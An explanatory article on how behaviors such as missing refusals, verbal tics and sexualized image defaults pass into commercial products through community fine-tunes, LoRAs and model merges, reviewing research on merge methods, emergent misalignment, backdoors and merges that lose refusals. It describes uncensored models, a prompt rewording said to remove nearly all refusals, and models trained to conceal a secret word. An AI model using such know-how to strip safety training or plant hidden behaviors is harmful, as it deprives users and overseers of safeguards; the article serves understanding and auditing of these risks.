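# Behaviors inherited from community fine-tunes and model merges in commercial products

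## Base models, community fine-tunes, LoRAs and merges

In 2021 AI Dungeon, a text game in which a language model continues a story the player types, banned some players for passages the model had written. In a later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, the company blamed unsafe text in its fine-tuning data and in OpenAI's underlying model.

Many companies that sell a chatbot, a story game or a portrait app start from a model that somebody else has published instead of training one from scratch. That model is often a copy of an earlier one that a hobbyist or small group has altered. An inherited behavior is a disposition that a model or product shows because one of its components had it, such as a tendency to sexualize pictures of women, a stock phrase that turns up in every story, or a missing refusal. The maker of the product never chose the behavior and may not know where it came from.

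### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Most layers multiply the list by a matrix, a large grid of stored numbers called weights, and pass on the result. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's output with an example and adjusting them slightly to reduce the error. A checkpoint is a saved file containing all the weights. The same weights produce all of the model's behaviors, so a company that downloads a model for its prose also gets its other behaviors.

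A base model is an openly released model that other models are built from. Examples are Stable Diffusion and Flux for images, and Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models for text. Some writers use the term only for models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Here it means any such starting model, including one already trained to chat and to refuse requests.

Fine-tuning is further training that begins from those weights. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write it as a change from Φ₀, the base model's weights, to Φ₀ + ΔΦ. ΔΦ is the weight difference, the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, which research papers also call a task vector. It has as many entries as the model itself and holds everything that fine-tuning added, whether or not it was wanted. Somebody who fine-tunes a model on romance stories to get livelier dialogue also trains it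 on whatever else those stories have in common. Sometimes the effect extends well beyond the examples. When training on narrow harmful data produces broad harmful behavior, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

A community fine-tune is a model that hobbyists or small groups have fine-tuned and published for others. Some are meant to be uncensored, which means they no longer refuse requests that their base model would refuse.

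### LoRA: a small file of changes

Full fine-tuning is expensive, because the computer has to adjust every weight and keep running averages for each one while it does so. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the base model and trains a small correction instead. For a layer with weight matrix W₀, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀, so one can add the two. Whoever trains the LoRA chooses r, which is called the rank. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to its base.

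Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer adjusts all 16,777,216 of its weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of parameters in a LoRA as the rank times the sum of the layer's two dimensions. At rank 16, that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, or about 0.8 percent of the number in the full matrix.

Hu and colleagues guessed that a model needs only a structurally simple change to learn a new task, even when the model itself is complex. On OpenAI's 175-billion-weight GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. By applying LoRA to only some of the matrices, at rank 4, they cut the file for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The small file can still change the model's behavior substantially. On the four language models they tested, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning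 or better.

Microsoft developed LoRA, and amateurs soon began using it to generate images. CTPwiki's *LoRA*, a page on a university wiki, describes people training LoRAs to produce a particular genre of manga, imitate black-and-white film noir, or fix badly drawn hands. According to the page, training takes about 30 minutes on a recent Apple computer.

A LoRA can be distributed as a separate file alongside the base model. Its user can also compute W = W₀ + BA once, save the result as an ordinary checkpoint and discard the parts. Hu and colleagues suggest this for deployed products because the model then runs no slower than a full fine-tune. Someone tracing a behavior who has the separate file can subtract BA to recover W₀ and check whether the behavior disappears. If the file is missing, the merged checkpoint has the usual size and shape, so neither indicates that a LoRA was used.

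### Merges

A merge is a model made by doing arithmetic on the weights of two or more existing models, such as averaging them. It is usually not trained further.

Averaging two networks with separate origins generally produces a useless model, because the units in each fall into an arbitrary order during training and the average mixes unrelated parts. Models with a common base avoid this problem. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little and keeps each unit in roughly the role it had in the base model. Hobbyists therefore mostly merge within a family, Llama with Llama and Mistral with Mistral. Another practice, "FrankenMerging", stacks layers from several models into a bigger one without averaging them. The popular Goliath-120b was made this way.

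Merging is attractive because it needs no training data and very little computing power. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes the free program that hobbyists commonly use, which has produced thousands of models. The user writes a short text file that names the models, the method and the proportions, and doesn't need to code. The program loads only the pieces of each model it needs at the time, so it runs on a laptop with little memory and no graphics processor.

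A merge can also outperform both of its parents. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical fine-tune of Llama 2, with Llama 2's own chat version. A plain interpolation between the two scored 75.6 on a set of biomedical research questions, compared with 71.4 and 73.4 for the parents, and it also beat both on general knowledge. But a merge made with another method scored 36.4 on medical licensing questions, below Meditron's 38.4.

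Searching for the best merge recipe takes more computing than making one merge, because the computer has to test every candidate. *MERGE³* (2025) reports that a single high-end gaming card could evaluate 0.67 merged models an hour on 1,000 school arithmetic problems each, or about 17 an hour on 20 problems each. Such a search picks the merge that is best at arithmetic, but its score doesn't show whether it also flirts, repeats itself or has stopped refusing requests. Merges did well on such scores, and *MERGE³* reports that they made up around 30 percent of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

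A person can make a merge without training data, and so without ever looking at the data behind its parent models, which may themselves be merges. A model's lineage is the full record of which models it came from and how. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a field for recording part of this lineage on the model's page. The uploader can name the base model, or several for a merge, and the new model's relation to it can be fine-tune, adapter (which covers LoRAs), merge or quantized version (a copy with its weights rounded to save memory). The field depends on the uploader to fill it in and lists only the model's immediate parents.

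### The layers behind what a customer sees

By the time a customer reads a reply or looks at a picture, as many as six layers may have shaped it:

1. The base model, with whatever habits its developer's data and training left in it.
2. A community fine-tune or LoRA, which can add a habit or suppress one that the base model had.
3. A merge, which mixes the habits of several models in proportions that perhaps nobody has tested.
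4. The company's own training on top of these.
5. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the company puts in front of every conversation and that the customer normally does not see.
6. The output filter, a separate program that blocks or replaces a result after the model has produced it.

Few products disclose the base models, fine-tunes, LoRAs or merges they use. AI Dungeon is unusually open. Its *AI Models and their Differences* includes a model called Madness, which a hobbyist, DavidAU, made by merging various fine-tunes and merges of a Mistral model. Even there, customers can't always tell which model they are using, because two of the game's options switch at random between several models. The company does not name those models because the mix keeps changing.

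Any of the layers can cause a behavior, and most can hide one. The best-documented case of a verbal tic came from a developer's own training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT took to mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors; use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced this to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. Replies in that personality made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". The habit also grew in training samples without the personality, and it appeared in GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality to users. Because GPT-5.5 had already been trained, OpenAI added a line to the instructions of Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit, and published a command that removes the line. A Codex customer would have seen few of these mentions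 and might have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the habit. If a startup's product had shown the same tic, an outsider might well have blamed a community fine-tune.

An app's prompts can also strongly affect its output. MIT Technology Review (2022) found that the portrait app Lensa produced starkly different results when the gender setting changed, probably because the app switched to a different set of prompts.

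Refusals are harder to trace to a source. AI Dungeon offers Hermes 3, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 by the group Nous Research. According to AI Dungeon, Nous intended to remove the base model's refusals but did not fully succeed, and Hermes 3 still breaks off stories, sometimes over violence that the story does not contain. This account implies that the refusals come from the base model and survived the fine-tuning. That may be right, but Nous's own training examples could also have contained refusals, and AI Dungeon reports no test that would distinguish the two explanations. The prompt also has a large effect. The company advises players who use the largest version to replace the role of "dungeon master" in the instructions with that of an assistant who writes anything, and says this removes nearly all refusals, even though the weights stay the same.

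A resemblance between a product and a hobbyist model is weak evidence that the product inherited a behavior from the community layer. Stronger evidence starts with showing that the product contains the community component, either from its lineage or from a fingerprint, meaning a pattern in a model's weights or outputs that its descendants share and unrelated models do not. The component must also show the behavior when run alone, and the base model, given the same prompts and settings, must lack it or show it less. The best test is to remove the suspected component and check whether the behavior persists. The company behind AI Dungeon did roughly this in 2021. It removed the unsafe text that players had found in its training data and trained a new model, but the unsafe passages continued, so it turned its attention to the underlying OpenAI model. The problem came partly from the data, which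 was the company's own responsibility, and partly from the OpenAI model, so the case belongs to the fourth and first layers.

### Inheritance, misuse and planted backdoors

Misuse and inheritance can produce the same harmful image or text, but they call for different remedies. In misuse, the user wants the harmful result and works to get it. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reports on plaintiffs suing Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Stability AI, who say the companies' tools were used to make sexually explicit images of them as children. Someone asked for those images, whatever the courts decide about the companies. In inheritance, the harmful result is unrequested, as when a customer asks for an ordinary portrait and gets an undressed one.

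A backdoor is a behavior that somebody deliberately trains into a model and conceals, typically so that it appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Like an unintended behavior, it can reach a product through a fine-tune or merge that a company adopts in good faith. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify backdoors as attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US standards institute NIST. According to the OECD's summary, the report sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and distinguishes between poisoning (tampering with training data), supply-chain attacks and misuse. Such a scheme doesn't cover ordinary inheritance, because there is no attacker. For example, a hobbyist who trains a model on too many pin-ups doesn't intend to harm a portrait app that is later built on it.

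These cases can overlap. Whoever makes an uncensored model removes its refusals on purpose but usually says so, so the model is not a backdoor. If a company builds on it without noticing, its product inherits the missing refusals, and a user who exploits them is also misusing the product. The distinction matters most for testing. An inherited habit tends to show up under ordinary prompts if someone runs enough of them and compares the answers with the base model's. A backdoor with a well-chosen trigger may pass the same test.

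## How merging passes on a source model's behavior

Merging normally involves no training, so a merged model's behavior can come only from the weights of its source models. Whether it keeps a particular source model's habit depends on the merging formula and on what the other models contain, and in experiments so far the other models have mattered more.

### Weight differences and plain averages

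Most merge formulas work with weight differences. With θ₀ for the base model's weights and θ_A for those of fine-tune A, A's difference is

τ_A = θ_A − θ₀

Suppose a base model has only three weights, (1.0, 2.0, 0.0). Fine-tune A differs from the base by (0.4, 0, 0.2) and fine-tune B by (−0.2, 0.6, 0), so model A is (1.4, 2.0, 0.2) and model B is (0.8, 2.6, 0.0). Training raised the first weight in A and lowered it in B. The second weight changed only in B, and the third only in A.

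A linear merge is a weighted average, in which α is B's share:

θ = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B = θ₀ + (1 − α)τ_A + ατ_B

Averaging the two fine-tunes equally gives (1.1, 2.3, 0.1). The average keeps half of each change that only one parent made, and the opposite changes to the first weight mostly cancel. If both fine-tunes had raised the third weight by 0.2, the average would have kept the full 0.2. An equal merge of ten models keeps a tenth of a change that only one of them made and all of a change that they share. This is the simplest reason to expect shared habits to survive merging and unshared ones to fade.

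A variant called task arithmetic adds the differences and multiplies the sum by a scale λ, giving θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B). At λ = 1 the toy result is (1.2, 2.6, 0.2), so the unshared changes keep their full size. Whoever makes the merge chooses λ, usually based on benchmark scores.

The arithmetic alone doesn't predict how the merged model behaves, because a network's behavior is not proportional to its weights. Halving a change to the weights may leave a habit intact or remove it. Song and Zheng give a bound for an equal average of two models, in which the merged model's error exceeds the mean of its parents' errors by at most (L/8)‖θ_A − θ_B‖². L measures how sharply the error curves as the weights change, and ‖θ_A − θ_B‖² is the squared distance between the parents' weights, which is small for fine-tunes of one base model. But the bound applies to overall error on a task, so a merged model can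 satisfy it whether or not it has a particular habit.

### SLERP, TIES and DARE

Averaging two lists of weights that point in different directions gives a shorter list, much as the midpoint of two spots on a globe lies beneath the surface. SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, follows the curve instead:

θ = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_B

Ω is the angle between the two models' weights. In the toy example it is about 18.5 degrees, so with equal shares each model gets a multiplier of 0.507 instead of 0.5, and the result, (1.11, 2.33, 0.10), is almost the plain average. Real fine-tunes of one base model typically differ by far less than these two, so SLERP should pass on their behavior much as averaging does. In Arcee AI's *mergekit*, plain SLERP accepts only two models at a time.

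Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identify two ways in which averaging weakens a parent's changes. An important change in one model gets averaged with unimportant ones in the others, and changes of opposite sign cancel. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim. In each difference, keep the k percent of entries with the largest absolute size and set the rest to zero. The default is 20 percent.
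2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the entries that remain. The sign of the sum wins.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the entries with the winning sign, ignoring zeros.

The result is θ₀ + λτ, where τ is the merged difference and λ is 1 by default. Without trimming, the result in the toy example is (1.4, 2.6, 0.2). For the first weight, 0.4 is larger in magnitude than −0.2, so TIES drops B's entry and keeps A's at full size. The other two weights have one nonzero entry each, which TIES also keeps at full size. If trimming kept only the largest entry of each difference, the result would be (1.4, 2.6, 0.0), without A's change to the third weight.

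Yadav and colleagues tested trimming on models for eleven tasks and found that keeping only the largest 20 percent of entries worked about as well as keeping all of them. Sign conflicts occurred even between two models and became more common as they added more. TIES beat the strongest rival method by an average of 2.3 percentage points on language tasks and 1.7 on vision tasks, all of which measured skills the models were meant to have.

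DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins out a difference at random. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. An entry δ therefore has the expected value

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

so on average each layer's output stays the same. At p = 0.5, DARE might drop A's third entry and B's first. It would double the others, and an equal average would give (1.4, 2.6, 0.0). Another draw could give (0.8, 2.0, 0.2). Over many draws the mean is (1.1, 2.3, 0.1), the same as the plain average. Real layers add up thousands of entries, so the random errors largely cancel.

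In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that DARE could remove 90 percent of a difference, and sometimes 99 percent, with little effect on a model's skills. Bigger models tolerated more removal. Without rescaling, dropping even 30 or 40 percent noticeably hurt performance. DARE also needs the differences to be small. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moved weights by less than 0.002, but DARE failed when long further pretraining moved them by about 0.03. People use DARE as a first step before another method. DARE-TIES, for example, replaces the trimming step of TIES with random dropping.

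If a fine-tune's wanted skills remain after nine tenths of its changes are discarded, there is little reason to expect its unwanted behaviors to disappear.

### Merges that lose refusals

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues reported early evidence that merging spreads misalignment in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024). They worked with two general chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and three specialists: OpenBioLLM for biomedicine, MAmmoTH for science and mathematics, and WizardMath. They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge the answers. It judged 91.5% of Mistral's answers and 97.9% of Llama's to be safe, but only 64.8% of MAmmoTH's and 48.3% of OpenBioLLM's. Someone who adds OpenBioLLM to a merge for its medical knowledge is therefore also adding a model that answers about half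 of these prompts unsafely.

They merged the pairs with TIES, DARE-TIES and SLERP, and chose the mixing weights in three ways. A grid search tried many settings and kept the merge with the best subject accuracy. An evolutionary search called EvoMM improved the settings over many rounds, guided by subject questions. The third search, their remedy, also used safety questions. They also tried LM-Cocktail, a weighted average that gives more weight to models that do well on a few sample questions.

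| Merge | Grid search | Search with subject questions | Search with safety questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral + MAmmoTH, TIES | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Mistral + MAmmoTH, DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| Mistral + MAmmoTH, SLERP | 75.1 | 71.9 | 77.6 |
| Mistral + MAmmoTH, LM-Cocktail | – | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Llama + OpenBioLLM, TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Llama + OpenBioLLM, DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
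| Llama + OpenBioLLM, SLERP | 82.3 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Llama + OpenBioLLM, LM-Cocktail | – | 92.6 | 94.1 |

The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits the Mistral merges better than the Llama ones. The midpoint between the safety scores of Mistral and MAmmoTH is 78.2, and every merge made without safety questions scored below it, two of them lower than MAmmoTH itself. The midpoint between Llama and OpenBioLLM is 73.1, and every merge scored above it. The mixing weights weren't necessarily equal, so the midpoints are only a rough guide, but the safety of these merges clearly wasn't a simple blend of their parents'.

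Adding WizardMath to the merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH made it less safe. The search guided by subject questions produced merges that scored 49.1 with TIES and 48.3 with DARE-TIES, although the least safe source model scored 65.0. Hammoud and colleagues also tested a seven-model community merge that people had downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. It scored 53.0, although its source models scored between 61.8 and 93.0. Testing every source model therefore doesn't establish a minimum safety score for the merge.

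The formula suggests one possible reason. Hammoud and colleagues measured each specialist's difference from the chat model, θ_specialist − θ_chat. With two specialists and scales λ₁ and λ₂, simple task arithmetic gives

θ = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)θ_chat + λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂

If each scale is 0.7, the chat model's multiplier is −0.4. If the specialists did not start from that chat model, the merge partly subtracts the training that taught the chat model to refuse. TIES and DARE-TIES are more complicated than this formula, and the paper doesn't test this explanation.

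The remedy treats refusal as another skill to optimize. The first step is to generate two sets of data. For the refusal set, an uncensored model generates harmful questions, every ingredient answers them, and Llama Guard 2 identifies the refusals. The procedure keeps one refusal per question and discards questions that no ingredient refused. For the subject set, each specialist generates questions in its own subject and answers them. The second step is to search for mixing weights that do well on both sets.

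For the Llama pair, this brought safety back to about 96 while keeping subject accuracy within a point of the grid search's. The Mistral pair reached only about 78, well below Mistral's own 91.5, so changing the proportions evidently couldn't recover all the lost refusals. Each evolutionary search took about 45 minutes on four data-center GPUs, and 200 questions per set worked nearly as well as 1,000. The method needs at least one source model that refuses, so it can't help a merge made entirely of uncensored models. Llama Guard 2 also selected the refusals and graded the final models, which may inflate the results somewhat.

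### What both parents have and what only one has

People want to keep refusals, and in these merges one parent refused far more often than the other. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) had already studied unwanted traits in *Fuse to Forget*. They trained copies of BERT, a small language model, to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones, and planted shortcuts in the training data, such as a special token that revealed the answer. When they averaged two copies with different shortcuts, the merged model could still classify reviews but had largely lost both shortcuts. When the copies had one shortcut in common, the merged model kept it with a small loss of accuracy. Averaging six copies with different shortcuts removed nearly all of them.

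They found a similar effect with social bias. Averaging a tweet classifier biased by the author's gender with one biased by age reduced the biases by up to 68 percent without harming accuracy. Their analysis suggests that the models encode what they share in similar weights and everything else in separate sets of weights.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied the same question in chat models with emergent misalignment. They used published LoRAs for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on bad medical or risky financial advice. Models with these LoRAs give harmful answers to questions about the LoRA's own subject and to unrelated questions, such as what to do when bored. A second language model graded the answers, and Zhou and Rodolà report how much of the original rate of misaligned answers remained after merging.

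The merge was linear, (1 − α)ΔW + αΔW_partner, where α is the partner's share. The partner was either a LoRA misaligned through training on the other subject or a benign one rescaled to match the first in size. The percentages below are for broad misalignment, meaning harmful answers to unrelated questions. With a misaligned partner, 100 percent would mean that the merge's rate was exactly the weighted average of its parents' rates.

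| Partner's share | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 0% |
| 60% | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

Merges of two misaligned parents thus kept 83 to 96 percent of the parents' broad misalignment across the mixing range, even though one parent had learned from medical advice and the other from financial advice. Merging a misaligned parent with a benign one at equal weight left 0 to 1 percent. The misalignment fell much more steeply than the toy average would suggest. Even when the misaligned LoRA made up 70 percent of the mixture, only 37 percent of the behavior remained on Qwen and 19 percent on Llama.

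The narrow harmful behavior, bad advice in the trained subject, outlasted the broad misalignment. When the benign partner made up 40 percent of a merge with the medical LoRA on Qwen, 10 percent of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37 percent of the narrow behavior. Across four LoRAs and seven mixing weights, the gap was statistically clear in 22 of 28 cases and never clearly reversed. A company that tests such a merge with general questions could find little misalignment even though the model still gives dangerous answers about medicines. This risk applies mainly to merges where the harmful component has more than half the weight, because at equal weight the narrow behavior had almost disappeared too.

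Zhou and Rodolà attribute the gap between the narrow and broad behaviors to redundancy. They took single LoRAs and kept only random subsets of their entries, without merging them with anything else. The narrow behavior survived better than the broad one in all 30 comparisons. Training seems to spread the narrow behavior over more of the weight difference, so the remaining entries can still produce it.

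The gap also appeared when the partner was a mathematics LoRA or a retrieval LoRA. Without the rescaling, however, the retrieval LoRA removed both kinds of misalignment with a share of only 10 percent. The percentages in a merge recipe are therefore a poor measure of influence. A component with a small share can dominate if its training changed the weights a lot or strongly opposed the behavior.

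### Why reducing interference can destroy a behavior

Zhou and Rodolà found that harmful behavior survived a linear merge better than a TIES merge. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the toy example, where TIES moved the merged weights by (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) and averaging moved them by only (0.1, 0.3, 0.1). On Qwen, with a benign partner at 10 percent, the linear merge kept 85 percent of both the broad misalignment and the narrow behavior, while TIES kept 48 percent of the broad and 66 percent of the narrow. With the partner at 30 percent, the linear merge kept 34 percent of the broad and 50 percent of the narrow, while TIES kept 8 and 30 percent. TIES also kept less than the linear merge on Llama.

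Trimming explains only part of this. On Qwen, keeping just the largest quarter of a LoRA's entries preserved 74 percent of its broad misalignment and 86 percent of the narrow behavior. The sign election looks more important. At the 10 percent share, plain DARE kept 86 percent of the broad misalignment on Qwen and 71 percent on Llama, about as much as the linear merge. DARE-TIES, which adds the sign election, kept 55 and 37 percent.

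In the toy example, B's training lowered the first weight by 0.2, but averaging raises it by 0.1 and TIES raises it by 0.4. The cosine of the angle between two differences is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine between B's difference and the merged one is 0.76 after averaging but 0.59 after TIES. For A, it rises from 0.40 to 0.60. TIES keeps entries large but can turn the whole difference away from one of the parents. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that changing the direction of a difference does more damage than thinning it out.

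In one of their tests, keeping a random half of a LoRA's entries left only 1 percent of its broad misalignment, which appears to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that DARE can safely discard 90 percent of a weight difference. Rescaling probably explains the discrepancy, because DARE enlarges the surviving entries, whereas this test apparently left them unchanged.

TIES damaged both the narrow and the broad behavior when the partner was benign, and it could damage wanted traits in the same way, so these results don't make it a safety measure. In Hammoud and colleagues' grid searches, the TIES merge was safer than the SLERP merge for the Llama pair but slightly less safe for the Mistral pair.

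### Whether a merge can create a behavior

Zhou and Rodolà also tested whether merging could produce a behavior that neither parent showed strongly. They used activation oracles, which are LoRAs that let a model answer questions about another model's internal numbers. One oracle was trained to classify those numbers, another to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third to do both. Each oracle had to find a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7 percent of the time, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5 percent and merges of those two reached between 6.2 and 12.6 percent.

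A linear merge can only add up multiples of its parents' differences from the base model. In the toy example, no mixture of A and B raises only the third weight, because using A also moves the first weight, and canceling that with B moves the second. Measured by squared size, the best combination of the two single-task oracles reproduced only 37 percent of the jointly trained oracle's difference, and 30 percent on Gemma 2 9B. The missing part scored zero by itself, but accuracy rose steadily as Zhou and Rodolà added it back.

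A habit that needs two kinds of training at once probably won't arise from merging two models that each had one kind. But a merge can lose refusals that each source model would have given, since Hammoud and colleagues' merges became less safe than any of the models they combined.

Zhou and Rodolà merged only LoRAs in their experiments, whereas many community merges combine full checkpoints, which also changes parts of the network that a LoRA leaves alone. They tested four base models, two for misalignment and two for the oracles, and no image models. Their grading was reasonably reliable, as the first language model's grades closely matched those of a second model and of one person who checked 62 answers.

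### Dilution of wanted traits

Merging also dilutes traits that a developer added on purpose. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each with its untuned base model. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell as the base model's share grew, then leveled off near the base model's own score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62 percent for Qwen. One would expect this if both versions have the knowledge but only the tuned one has learned to avoid harmful output.

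Such a merge is not always at least as safe as the untuned model, since some merges in Hammoud and colleagues' tests scored below all the models they combined. The paper's claim that it always is may still be true of these pairs.

Mixing a harmful model into a merge also has a different effect from mixing harmful examples into training data. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) compares merges of two fine-tuned Llama models with 21 checkpoints trained on matching proportions of harmful data. The bias measures changed gradually with the mixing ratio in the merges, but in the trained checkpoints they changed in a single step between 0 and 10 percent harmful data. Merging in a 10 percent share of a harmful model may therefore change a model less than training it on 10 percent harmful data, at least for the biases measured here.

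### Ingredients with similar training data

If every model in a community merge learned from the same collection of role-play stories, or from dialogues written by the same chatbot, the models would probably share many habits. These results suggest that the merge should then behave like Zhou and Rodolà's merge of two misaligned parents, with the shared habits largely intact at any mixing ratio, though none of the experiments tested this directly. Adding a fifth or sixth model trained on the same material would do little to dilute those habits, but adding one trained on different material might remove them quickly.

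This is an inference from LoRAs that give bad advice and from small classifiers with planted shortcuts. A stock phrase in a story model or a sexualized default in an image model may behave differently. Similar data also doesn't guarantee similar habits, since two people can train on the same stories with different settings and training times.

Shared ancestry has a more certain effect, because it follows from the arithmetic. Arcee AI's program can run merges in stages, feeding the output of one into the next. Suppose model A is an equal average of C and D, and model B is an equal average of C and E. An equal average of A and B is then half C, a quarter D and a quarter E. The recipe for this last merge lists only A and B, yet C has twice the weight of D or E, so its behaviors have a better chance of reaching the final model.

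## Sexualized and stylistic defaults in shared image models

A prompt such as "a woman reading" doesn't specify the woman's age, build, skin tone, clothing or pose, but an image model has to draw all of them anyway. A model's defaults are what it tends to draw when the prompt leaves such details out.

Base models have defaults before any hobbyist alters them. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) wrote sets of three prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a person, a woman or a man. They started each set from the same random noise, so only that word could change the picture. In three versions of Stable Diffusion, objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for each gender, but objects it didn't name appeared at different rates, and the musical instrument could change with the player's gender. Pictures of a "person" also looked more like those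 of a "man" than those of a "woman".

### How captions create defaults

Suppose a hobbyist wants a LoRA that paints in watercolor and collects thirty paintings to train it on. All of them happen to show a young, slim, pale woman in a low-cut dress. The captions read like this:

- "watercolor, woman reading by a window"
- "watercolor, woman with a red umbrella"
- "watercolor, woman feeding pigeons"

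At each training step, the program adds random noise ε to a painting and the network predicts that noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. Training reduces the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, C)‖²

Here x_t is the noisy picture, t indicates how much noise it contains, C is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. To predict the noise well, the network has to infer what the painting underneath looks like, and the caption helps with that.

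One of the thirty paintings shows an umbrella, and its caption mentions it, so the network can link the word to the object. All thirty show a young, slim, pale woman with a low neckline, but no caption mentions her age, build, skin or neckline. The only words in every caption are "watercolor" and "woman". The network lowers its error by associating these features with both words, and nothing in the data shows which word they belong to. A later prompt for "watercolor, woman repairing a bicycle" will probably produce a young, slim, pale woman in a low-cut dress.

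Better captions would solve only part of the problem. If every caption said "young woman", the two words would always occur together, and "woman" alone might still produce an image of a young woman. The hobbyist would also need paintings of older women, with captions that say so.

The low-rank structure of a LoRA helps explain why its effects reach prompts it wasn't made for. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, write the size of a LoRA's response to an input z as

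‖BAz‖² = Σ σ_j² (v_j · z)²

Each v_j is a direction the LoRA responds to, and σ_j is how strongly it responds. The response is zero only if the input is perpendicular to every v_j. Suppose the watercolor LoRA has one direction, with strength 2, and the encoded word "watercolor" overlaps with it by 0.9, "woman" by 0.6 and "teapot" by 0.1. The responses are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. A prompt that mentions a woman but not watercolor still gets two thirds of the response that "watercolor" would produce.

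Qiu and colleagues want to help moderators find out what a LoRA with no description was trained to draw. They assume the intended subject leaves a stronger trace than incidental content because all the training pictures share it. But in the watercolor example, the pictures share the low neckline as much as the brushwork, so by the same reasoning both should leave a strong trace.

This account of captions is inferred from the training objective. A direct test would train two LoRAs on the same pictures with different captions and compare the women in their images. There is better evidence that training on a few pictures causes unintended changes. Laria, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DriftScope*, gave a base model and its fine-tuned versions the same 10,000 prompts and the same starting noise. Some of the fine-tunes had been trained to depict a particular dog from a handful of photographs.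 A second program identified recognizable concepts in each image and measured how much more or less often each one appeared after fine-tuning. Rerunning the base model with different noise hardly changed these frequencies, but most of the fine-tunes made some concepts much more or less common.

Average scores can miss such shifts. In another test, Laria and colleagues used each model's pictures to build a classifier for flower species. Across ten fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy fell by an average of 2.88 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 12.21, so some fine-tunes lost far more accuracy than the average suggests. None of the four fine-tuning methods they tested was LoRA, and they did not look at how the models draw people. The general finding should carry over to LoRAs, since a LoRA also changes weights that many prompts use, but the size of the effect may differ.

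### Who writes the captions

Most hobbyists use a program to caption their training images. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models. Many files still contained text from their training, and Wagner and Cetinic could tell which kind of program had written the captions for about 11,000 models. More than 70 percent of these matched programs trained on the tags of Danbooru, an anime image board. These programs write lists of tags, such as "1girl, red dress, white background". Another 14 percent matched CLIP Interrogator, which writes full sentences.

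The choice of captioning program determines which image features have their own terms. Danbooru has many sexually explicit tags but comparatively few for subjects such as nature or art history, while CLIP Interrogator's vocabulary contains no explicit sexual terms. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category, and about 5.6 percent had tags that usually refer to sexualized depictions of minors.

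The explicit vocabulary shows what many of the training pictures contained, but by the reasoning above, it may also make nudity easier to avoid. The network can associate nudity with its tag, and a user who leaves out the tag may not get it. If CLIP Interrogator captions the same picture, the caption may have no word for the nudity, and the network may associate it with "woman" instead. Wagner and Cetinic didn't test whether the two kinds of captions lead to different defaults.

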